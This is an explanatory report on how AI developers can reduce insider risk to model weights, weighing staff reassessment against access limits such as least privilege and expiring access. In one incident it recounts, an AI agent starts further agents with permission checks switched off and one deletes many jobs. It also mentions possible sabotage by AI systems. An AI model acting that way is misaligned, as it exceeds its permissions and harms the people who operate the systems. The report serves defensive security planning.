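# Reducing reliance on staff trustworthiness at AI developers: reassessing people compared with limiting their access

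## Who can reach model weights, and two ways to limit the risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models store each model's weights in files. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Some of the company's staff can access these files, and any one of them could copy them, sell them or post them online.

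A developer can limit the risk from people with access to model weights in two ways. Reassessment means checking after hiring whether a person can still be trusted with access, for instance by repeating the background check every few years. Access design means arranging systems and procedures so that no one person can do much harm, whatever that person intends. The two approaches have different drawbacks and fail in different ways. In practice, a developer needs to know how far good access design can reduce its reliance on judging people correctly.

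### Why a single copy is a complete loss

Producing weights takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of this. To run a stolen copy, the thief needs computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the design of the network that the weights fit into. Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

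Most of the developer's safeguards don't apply to a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. The developer can block dangerous requests, keep logs and ban accounts only when people use the model through its online service. The copy is also trained to refuse certain requests, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted in its May 2025 safety policy that further training would probably remove such safeguards easily.

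The developer also cannot get the file back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Unlike most of what companies protect, model weights are useful to a thief almost only as a complete set. Stealing a tenth of a customer database does perhaps a tenth of the damage, whereas a tenth of the weights is close to worthless. This helps defenders, because a thief has to move the whole set. RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow, and moving that much data takes time and creates noticeable network traffic.

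### Which staff work with the weights

Training engineers run the jobs that produce the weights. Those jobs also save checkpoints, complete copies of the model partway through training, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. Inference engineers load the finished weights onto the servers that handle customer requests. Fine-tuning teams start from an existing checkpoint and produce a modified one. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, look inside the network while it runs and sometimes examine the weights directly. Infrastructure staff run the storage and computing clusters, and they may be able to read any file there even if their work doesn't require the model.

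In nearly all of these jobs, only the program has to read the weights, not the person running it. RAND also observed that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so a developer can put copy-resistant interfaces between staff and the weights. In contrast, RAND noted that researchers and engineers need to know the architecture in detail, and that it is small enough for one of them to memorize and take out. People disagree, even within a single company, about how many people need real access to weights.

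### Four ways a trusted account leads to a theft

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which applies the idea of insider risk to AI models working inside government agencies, quotes a US definition under which an insider does harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

 The word "unwittingly" matters, because only some of the people who endanger weights mean to.

The simplest case is an employee who chooses to steal model weights for money, out of a grievance, or on behalf of someone else. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery and candidate placement, in which an attacker gets its own person hired. Reassessment mainly targets deliberate theft, since a change in someone's finances, conduct or loyalties may leave traces that a check can detect.

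An employee may also act because they were pressured or tricked. RAND's list includes extortion and social engineering, which means manipulating someone into handing over a password or approving a request. A reviewer may notice a coerced employee's debts, or the employee may report the threat. But if an employee believes a fake message from a manager, a reviewer has nothing to find.

Staff can expose model weights through carelessness, by leaving an extra copy of a checkpoint in poorly protected storage, exposing a password or misconfiguring a server, and an outsider may later take advantage. AI agents create more ways for carelessness to cause harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led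 the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered that employee's AI use, so the company learned of the problem from the deletion. Anthropic thinks it was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Finally, an outsider can take over an employee's account, and the company's systems can't tell the two apart. Reassessing staff doesn't help, because the employee may be entirely trustworthy. Limiting access still works, because it restricts what the account can do. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, one of which remained accessible for about two weeks. The key let them use the models, but they did not reach any weights.

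However, access controls differ in whom they restrict. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls around its weights. Several mainly hinder outsiders: hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid. An employee at an approved machine passes all three. Two other controls also restrict that employee. One requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and the other, an egress limit, caps how fast data can leave a sensitive environment.

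### Expected thefts per year

A simple expression puts these measures on one scale:

expected thefts per year = N × p × s

N is the number of people with access, p is the chance that each of them tries to steal the weights in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have access, one in 5,000 tries each year, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of thefts is 1,000 × 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, or one per decade. Cutting access to 100 people lowers this to one per century. Keeping all 1,000 people and lowering s from 0.5 to 0.05 has the same effect. In the original case, a reassessment programme that stopped half of the would-be thieves in time would lower the rate to one theft every twenty years.

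Reassessment affects p by removing people whose risk has grown and perhaps by deterring others. Cutting privileged roles and promptly revoking access when people leave both reduce N. Approvals by a second person, egress limits and research interfaces that hide the raw numbers all affect s. Anthropic's page tracking its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists plans from October 2024 that affect both N and s. The company intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, to grant temporary access only with a justification and an employee's approval, and to give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly.

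Because the terms multiply, a tenfold cut in any of them reduces the risk equally, so the choice depends on which cut is cheapest and which the company can verify. A developer can count N, the number of people with access, from its permission records. It can test s, the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, by paying people to try, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks. There is no comparable way to measure p, the chance that a person attempts a theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but differed widely on how feasible bribery, extortion and planted candidates are. The company also doesn't fully control p. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

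The expression treats everyone with access as alike, but the true figure is a sum over individuals. An administrator who can switch off the logs may have an s close to 1, while a researcher behind a well-built interface may have one close to 0. Removing a hundred such researchers from the access list therefore reduces the risk much less than the formula suggests, and removing one such administrator reduces it much more. N is also ambiguous when staff hold no permanent access but can request it for an hour. Counting only current holders makes N smaller, but everyone who could make the request is still a potential thief. The protection comes from whatever stands between the request and the file, which is reflected in s.

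For stolen credentials, p instead means the yearly chance that an outsider takes over a given account. N and s work as before, so fewer accounts and tighter limits on each one help against outsiders too.

### RAND's security levels

Developers and policymakers most often describe how well a company protects its weights using the scale from RAND's report. RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, with each class having all the abilities of the classes below it. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and, with their experts, scored how feasible each was for each class. Each security level is the protection needed against the matching class, and RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible.

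| Level | Attackers the level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND places disgruntled employees in its third class of attackers, so SL3 is the first level meant to stop a member of staff. A company that meets SL2 is defended only against outsiders of modest ability. At SL3, RAND also covers interfaces that let people use weights without being able to copy them. SL3 is not meant to stop an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, because that service's money, tools and planning put the operation in a higher class.

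### What developers say they cover

Anthropic has published its position on insiders several times, and its reasoning has changed. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set out the ASL-3 Security Standard for models above certain danger thresholds. The standard was meant to stop attackers including internal employees, hacktivists, criminal groups and corporate spies. But in a footnote, Anthropic limited its commitment on insiders to robust controls against "basic" risk, meaning risk from people without even time-limited access to systems that process weights. It classed the risk from people who have such access, or can request it, as "sophisticated" and out of scope.

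"Sophisticated" here describes access, not skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on the right cluster counts as sophisticated, while a gifted hacker in the finance department does not. Most of the people whose work involves weights count as sophisticated, so the company's promise excludes them. An online post titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputed whether the company kept even this narrower promise.

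Earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that defeats all the safeguards, than from theft of the weights, and that the relatively few employees capable of theft would not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it feared sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally requires no theft.

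The argument about weapons is essentially that N is small. That is a weak reason to ignore the product, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Unlike a jailbreak, which developers can patch, such a leak cannot be undone. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right if p and s are also low, but the changelog gives no estimate of either.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders but gave a different reason, saying that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the exclusion in its August 2026 report and added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. That claim covers OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are Anthropic's competitors. The August report again listed ten controls, but Anthropic redacted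 caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how far to rely on the second-person approval or the egress limit.

In version 3.4 of the policy, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, developers would have to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use them to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require internal compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that apply to everyone up to the chief executive. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

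Anthropic's own plan relies on detection. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims by January 1, 2027 to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. These records could deter a theft or expose one in preparation. But a search that runs only after the files have left would identify the thief without recovering them, so its value against weight theft depends on controls that slow copying.

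## Reassessing staff after they are hired

A background check at hiring covers a person's life up to that day. Afterwards, people can go into debt, divorce, change their politics or be approached by a foreign intelligence service, and an employer that never checks again may not find out. Reassessment is meant to catch such changes before they lead to a theft, and so lower p in the expression for expected thefts.

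For decades, governments have rechecked people who handle secrets, and proposals for AI developers mostly adapt the US system. The evidence on how well reassessment works also comes mainly from the US government. It concerns spies, who differ from people who steal model weights in important ways discussed below.

### The steps of a reassessment

A reassessment starts from the person's job. US agencies decide how deeply to vet someone based on how much damage a person in that post could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) applies the same idea to AI developers. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists. People who query unreleased models would have their foreign contacts reviewed more closely, and the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most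 scrutiny.

Commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past employment. According to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a US clearance investigation goes much further, covering finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, employment history and social media. The person fills in extensive forms, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Lying to the investigators can bring legal penalties as well as the loss of the job.

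Someone then has to judge the findings. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, list investigating and judging as separate duties, each with its own training. The people who judge, called adjudicators, follow written guidelines known as SEAD-4, which Just Security suggests AI developers could adapt for their most sensitive roles. The factors in the guidelines include foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability. Adjudicators consider the whole person, so someone with a large debt does not automatically lose access.

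If nothing worrying turns up, the person keeps access until the next check. Otherwise the employer can ask for an explanation, help the person with the underlying problem, watch their account more closely, suspend their access, or move or dismiss them.

### Three ways to decide when to check

A developer can rescreen everyone on a fixed schedule, run automated searches all the time, or wait for an event that raises concern.

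| | Rescreening | Continuous evaluation | Event-triggered check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A date in the calendar | A new entry in a record, such as an arrest or a court judgment for debt | A colleague's report, a security alert or a move to a more sensitive job |
| What it covers | A questionnaire, records and, for sensitive jobs, interviews | Databases that the employer can lawfully search | The event itself, and often a full rescreening |
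| Delay | Up to the whole interval | The time until the event reaches a database | The time until someone notices and reports it |
| What it misses | Anything that starts and ends between two dates | Grievances, beliefs and secret contacts, which enter no database | Anything that colleagues overlook or excuse |

The US government has been moving from checks at fixed intervals to continuous vetting. Under *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), cleared contractors no longer undergo periodic reinvestigations. They stay in continuous vetting and submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. DCSA still wants the questionnaire because up-to-date information from the contractor makes the automated record checks more effective.

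The change suggests that the government trusts the automated checks at least as much as the old reinvestigations, but an AI developer can't infer from it how many would-be spies the checks find. DCSA's guidance gives no figures for the number of alerts, the number that proved serious, or the number of people who lost access as a result.

Event-triggered checks depend on other staff, because colleagues often notice trouble before it appears in any database. The US standards agency NIST notes in its catalogue of security controls that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with coworkers often precede some types of insider crime. These signs reach the security team only if managers and human resources pass them on. They are weak evidence about any one person, because many people who quarrel with colleagues never commit such crimes.

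### The SL5 Standard's rules for AI staff

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the most detailed public rules for AI developers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (preliminary draft, March 2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. They assume attackers have budgets of up to $1 billion and can spend years on one operation.

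The draft sorts every job into one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. These levels grade jobs, unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, which grade the protection of the weights. The company reviews each job's level every year and whenever its duties or access change.

Staff at every level fill in what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the form that applicants for US security clearances complete, and the private version relies on sources that a company can lawfully access. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the employee and their references. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to every 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a higher level or a warning from continuous monitoring triggers an extra rescreening.

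Between rescreenings, checks range from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems at the highest. From SenL-3, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave the company. If risk indicators appear, the company can suspend an employee's access immediately.

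The intervals are short by government standards. US contractors with clearances now submit a new questionnaire every 60 months, so a weight custodian under the draft would go through a full rescreening more than four times as often. The intervals for the top and bottom levels differ by only five months, and the draft separates a custodian from an ordinary employee mainly through the interviews, the monitoring and the added obligations.

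Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting "inherently limited". A company cannot search government intelligence files or threaten prosecution for false answers on its forms, as the government can. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation to vet people well enough to guard against the attackers the paper considers. They also list dual authorization as especially important because of this weakness.

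The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on June 4, 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1. The revised rule, in the Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, keeps the same intervals and drops the sentence about inherent limits. It now lets a company either enter a formal government partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority, or adopt the five-level system by itself. The Task Force's *Open Questions* still include whether private vetting is sufficient for SL5.

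Government help has become more likely since the draft appeared. Just Security reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one form the partnerships could take. The government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access.

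It is also unclear how to screen people whose records are abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in other countries. For many of them, a US company may have no lawful or reliable way to check old addresses, debts or convictions. State law also constrains screening. In California, for example, an employer that commissions an outside investigative report must disclose its scope, obtain written consent and give the employee a copy on request. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and drive away talented staff.

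### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose a weight custodian who is rescreened every 13 months decides, at a random moment, to steal the weights. The next rescreening is on average 6.5 months away, half the interval. The average wait is 9 months at SenL-1 and 30 months with a five-year cycle.

Copying the weights takes far less time. A two-terabyte file moves over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours, or in under two days over a connection a tenth as fast. Rescreening can therefore stop a theft only if it happens to fall between the person's decision to steal the weights and the copying. If that gap is shorter than the interval between rescreenings, the chance of this is the length of the gap divided by the interval.

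| Time from decision to theft | 13-month interval | 18-month interval | Five-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| One month | 7.7% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Three months | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| Six months | 46% | 33% | 10% |

These figures assume that a check always detects a would-be thief if it happens while they are preparing. If it detects only four in five, a 13-month cycle stops about 6 percent of those who prepare for a month. In the earlier illustration, thefts would go from one every ten years to one every ten years and eight months.

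However, warning signs can appear long before a decision to steal, and when they do, reassessment can stop more thefts. Debts and grievances build up over months. To stop half of all would-be thieves with a 13-month cycle and a check that catches four in five, the signs would have to be visible about eight months before the theft. That seems plausible for an employee sliding into debt, but much less so for one who copies the files days after being threatened.

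Continuous evaluation removes most of the wait between rescreenings, but it can detect only events that enter a database. Its value depends on what share of would-be thieves trigger such an event in time, and on whether reviewers act on it. Slower copying helps every kind of check. If a cap on outgoing data stretched the copying from a day to three months, the chance that a 13-month rescreening fell during the copying would rise from about 0.3 percent to 23 percent, and monitoring would have three months to detect the traffic.

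### Why nearly everyone flagged is innocent

Thieves are rare, which creates a problem for any check that makes mistakes. The standard worked example comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the scientific evidence on polygraph testing, which focused on employee screening. The example has 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The review panel thought real polygraph screening could not be that accurate.

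If the polygraph is set to catch about 80 percent of spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are loyal. Only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, and two spies pass. If failing requires a stronger result, only 41 people fail, including two spies, and the other eight spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

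The same arithmetic applies to any check. If b is the share of staff who are spies, h the share of spies whom the check flags, and f the share of loyal staff whom it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged people who are spies = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

In the council's example, b is 0.001, h is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so about 0.5% of the flagged people would be spies. For half of them to be spies, f would have to fall to about 0.0008, or one false alarm for every 1,250 loyal employees.

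An AI developer might get worse results. In the earlier illustration, one of 1,000 people tries to steal the weights every five years. Rescreening all 1,000 every 13 months would take about 920 checks a year, which at the council's error rates would wrongly flag nearly 150 people annually. Over five years, the developer would have about 740 false alarms for one would-be thief. If the thief prepares for only a month, the check will probably fall outside that month, and the developer would have around 12,000 false alarms for each thief it caught.

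The last figure uses error rates from a hypothetical polygraph, so it is not a forecast. Background checks look at firmer facts than a change in heart rate, and they should raise fewer false alarms because undeclared foreign bank accounts are much rarer than nervousness among honest employees. But a careful thief may have no such account and show no nervousness. Without measured values of h and f for background checks, a developer cannot know how much better its system performs than the polygraph.

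The council advised using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee. That works if the follow-up is accurate. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a better one, but the council found no better test for deception. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several screening methods but found no serious research on doing so.

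The number of people flagged is also weak evidence of how safe a workforce is. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says a low number could help support a developer's case that its insider risk is acceptable, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a weak check also flags few people. The council, for example, expected polygraph programmes with few failures to miss most serious violators who do not confess. A developer could make the number more informative by reporting how often its process flags test cases with known problems. *Risk Reporting* also cautions that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

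### Spies who passed their checks

The longest public record of insiders who betrayed an employer's trust concerns espionage. The Pentagon set up a research centre on personnel security after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study by one of the centre's researchers, used published sources to analyse 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences. It could include only people whose cases became public, so the data leave out spies who were never caught and people whom vetting discouraged.

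Her findings on the 67 people who began after 1990 show how much a background check can miss. Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 41 and 45 percent in the two earlier periods. Divided loyalties came next, at 22 percent. A search for debt would therefore have found little in many cases, and so would a search for unexplained income, since 68 percent received no payment. Sixty percent volunteered without a recruiter approaching them first, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. Three-quarters passed information, and the authorities intercepted the rest before they could.

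Several of the best-known spies got through their agencies' checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. There were warning signs, including a $540,000 house he bought with cash on a government salary. Ana Montes, a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was already working for Cuba when she joined in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until 2001.

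The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) calls Robert Hanssen the most damaging spy in FBI history. He began spying in November 1979, three years after joining the bureau, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001. If the FBI had rescreened him every 13 months, it would have done so 19 times in that period. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test, so his case is better evidence that an agency can skip checks than that the checks don't work.

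Herbig also describes Kendall Myers, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in the late 1970s and told to find a job in Washington with access to secrets, the kind of candidate placement that RAND warned about. He joined the State Department in 1985 and received a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance. He and his wife, who never had access herself, spied for about 30 years without payment. Reassessment is meant to detect change, but in someone like Myers or Montes nothing changes after hiring, and each new check repeats questions the person has already answered successfully.

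Harold Nicholson is the strongest example in favour of routine checks. He was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and blamed a costly divorce for his actions. In October 1995 he did not pass a routine polygraph, which prompted surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. The polygraph was used as the council would later recommend, to trigger an investigation that produced real evidence.

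It still took 16 months from his first sale to the failed test and another 13 to the arrest. For an intelligence agency that is a success, because a spy passes information repeatedly and catching him sooner prevents further leaks. A weight thief needs to succeed only once, so a failed test 16 months later would come too late. The espionage cases therefore make reassessment look more effective than it would be at protecting weights, since employers had many chances to catch the spies and still took years.

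### What reassessment does well

Reassessment can prevent thefts by deterring people. Employees who expect a search of their finances and foreign contacts may decide not to steal, and people with something to hide may not apply. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent value, and that it also led people to admit violations. These benefits depend on how accurate people believe the test is, even if they are wrong. Employers may also trust the test too much, and the council warned that such overconfidence could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

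Deterrence is hard to measure for the same reason that p is. A developer that sees no thefts cannot tell whether its checks scared people off or nobody was tempted. Deterrence also works best on people who have time to think and a future to protect. An employee under threat from a foreign service may fear that service more than a rescreening.

The best argument for regular checks is that an employer can sometimes fix the problems that lead to theft. An employee who has fallen into debt, or whose relatives abroad have been threatened, may be loyal but frightened. An employer that learns of the problem early can arrange financial advice, contact the police, or remove the person's access to the weights until the problem passes. Nicholson's divorce was the kind of event a manager could have known about. Early help works only if staff expect it when they disclose a problem. If the employer dismisses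 everyone it flags, they will learn to hide their troubles. False alarms also do far less harm if they lead to a conversation than if they end a career.

Regular checks become more practical as the number of people with access falls, because a small security team can properly investigate a handful of false alarms. At the council's error rates, rescreening 50 custodians every 13 months would produce about seven false alarms a year, compared with nearly 150 for 1,000 people.

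Reassessment also covers knowledge that staff carry in their heads, which limits on copying files do not reach. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, describes them as spread across code, documents, communications and human expertise. Unlike model weights, they are hard to gather in one place and guard. A researcher can memorize a training method or an architecture, so the employer has to rely partly on that person's loyalty. Of the 62 people in Herbig's data who had no clearance when they began spying, 10 relied on their memory of secrets from earlier access.

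Even then, identifying the person who poses a risk may not be enough. DHRA, the Pentagon's human resources agency, describes how the CIA judged one of its officers, Douglas Groat, a security risk and put him on paid leave in 1993. Three years later, he tried to extort money from the CIA by threatening to reveal what he knew. Nicholson used his son to sell the Russians more of what he remembered for $47,000 while he was in prison.

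## Fewer privileged roles and access that expires

A developer can lower N in the expression for expected thefts by taking away a researcher's access to the weights, but it cannot make that researcher forget a training method.

The developer can reduce how many people may ever access the weights, and give those who remain access only for the hours when a task needs it. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that each person and program gets only the access its task requires. Giving fewer people access protects against every kind of thief. Time limits work well against outsiders with stolen credentials, but much less well against an employee who is willing to wait for a task that grants access.

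### Finding every copy and every path

A developer can only cut access that it knows about, so it starts by listing every copy of the weights. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organisation runs. Each may need its own copy, and researchers may make more on separate servers.

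RAND's benchmark for SL2 allows such extra copies if the developer protects them to the same standard and regularly searches for any that fall short. At SL3, the weights sit in a small number of central stores, and researchers cannot freely make more copies. Each full copy for a new data centre needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND treats centralising the copies as a prerequisite for many other controls, because a thief could use one forgotten copy to bypass them all. As an example of accidental exposure, RAND cites a 2023 press report that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

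The developer then has to list every path to each copy, and file permissions show only the most obvious ones. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) explains that the company's programs run under "production roles". Anyone in a role can read the data the role owns and run code with its authority. At a developer with the same arrangement, everyone in the role that serves the model could read the weights, even if no permission on the file named them. People who can edit the code that loads the weights also have a path to them, as do administrators who can add themselves to a role.

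Some access paths run outside the company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the computing providers that host them, so a complete list of them has to include some of those providers' staff. Contractors can also open paths that the developer has overlooked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route that let data-labelling contractors use Anthropic's models in 2026 stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped the company off. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, so the weakness was in discovering the route rather than in responding.

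### Removing access that came by default

Many people get access through the team they join. An engineer who joins the infrastructure group receives all of its permissions and may keep them after moving to other work. RAND's SL1 benchmark partly allows this, since it requires only a few predefined roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. At SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and frequently removes permissions that nobody needs any more. At SL3, nobody has persistent access.

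A developer can test what access a role needs. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend writing down what each kind of job must be able to do. The company then runs scenarios in which a person with that job tries to read, copy or delete data, and compares the results with what should have happened. An inference engineer, for example, should be able to restart a server but not copy a checkpoint. A developer can start more quickly by checking access logs, because people can probably lose permissions they have not used for months.

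### Google's Zero Touch Prod

People usually have permissions because some part of their job needs them, so a developer that removes permissions has to supply another way to do the work. Google calls its approach Zero Touch Prod, where "prod" is short for production, the live systems that serve users. Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) explained in their talk *Zero Touch Prod* that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency procedure.

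Part of their case is that risk grows with the number of people who have access. They assumed that a healthy on-call rotation needs 14 engineers, so 100 services put 1,400 people in a position to do damage. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is 1.4 percent for a single team (1 − 0.999^14) and 75 percent for all 1,400 people (1 − 0.999^1400). The same arithmetic applies to theft, where many tiny individual risks can add up to a large one.

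Czapiński and Wolafka described how to remove direct access in stages. Engineers start out on access lists that let them act directly on a service and its data. The company first sets up the system that runs its programs to check that each one came from reviewed source code. A single engineer can still shut a program down or bring back an old version with a known security flaw, so the company then puts safe proxies between engineers and services. These tools carry out a limited set of commands on an engineer's behalf, record who asked for what and why, and limit how often each person can ask. Risky commands also need a colleague's approval.

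By 2024, most of Google's staff had no command-line access to production machines. Teams that used to log in to run a known list of commands now use narrow tools built for those commands. Teams that cannot predict which commands they will need go through a proxy that checks each one. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep fuller access, subject to a colleague's approval.

Czapiński and Wolafka, engineers at Google, analysed a sample of the company's post-outage reports and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages they considered. The savings were significantly larger than the cost of adopting it. They also wanted to stop malicious insiders but did not estimate how many thefts or attacks the programme would prevent. An AI developer can still use the outage estimate to justify some of the work on reliability grounds alone,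 even though it cannot measure p.

### How many people need access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access its model weights. Some strongly asserted that a developer cannot secure its weights without reducing that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought interfaces that restrict what people can do with the weights would significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

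RAND's own SL3 benchmark allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights. At most 50 can work with the weights directly, on an isolated network with no outside connections and no storage devices going in or out. At most 100 can run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Only the limit on copying, the most dangerous kind of access, meets the demand to keep the number of people in the low tens.

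A calculation shows why the kind of access matters. Suppose the three groups do not overlap and, as in the earlier illustration, one person in 5,000 attempts a theft each year. Suppose also that attempts succeed half the time for the 20 people who can copy weights, one time in 10 for the 50 on the isolated network, and one time in 50 for the 100 behind the output limit.

expected thefts per year = 0.0002 × (20 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.02) = 0.0034

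That is about one theft every 300 years, and the 20 people who can copy account for 59 percent of the risk. Halving their number would cut the total by 29 percent, while halving the largest group would cut it by 6 percent. A limit in the low tens makes sense for people who can copy the files, but it reduces the risk little for people who work through a good interface. If half of all attempts got past the output limit, however, the group of 100 would account for about three-quarters of a much larger risk. The experts' disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts the interfaces.

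The people who called the cut infeasible also have a point. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give the user full access to the weights. A developer therefore has to rebuild some of its tools before it can meet the caps.

Outsiders have little information for judging how close developers are to these numbers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that 5.2 percent of the company's employees worked on security or related roles. Its account of how Anthropic protects model weights does not give the number of people who could request access to them. Anthropic excluded these people from its security standard, so the size of that exclusion is also unknown.

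### How just-in-time access works

Just-in-time access replaces a standing permission with a request. Google makes people "eligible" for a role instead of making them members, and an eligible person has none of the role's powers until a request succeeds. The process has six steps:

1. The person asks for a specific kind of access and proves their identity. Anthropic requires a physical security key for access to weights.
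2. The person gives a reason. Google's staff can attach a bug, ticket or customer case number, which, as Barrett and colleagues explain, lets software check whether the data that someone viewed belongs to the case they cited.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request.
4. The system issues a short-lived credential, a digital pass with an end time.
5. The system logs what the person does while the pass is valid.
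6. At the end time, other systems stop accepting the pass. Google's grants typically last less than a day.

The last step of just-in-time access means that nobody has to remember to remove the permission, whereas standing access continues until someone does.

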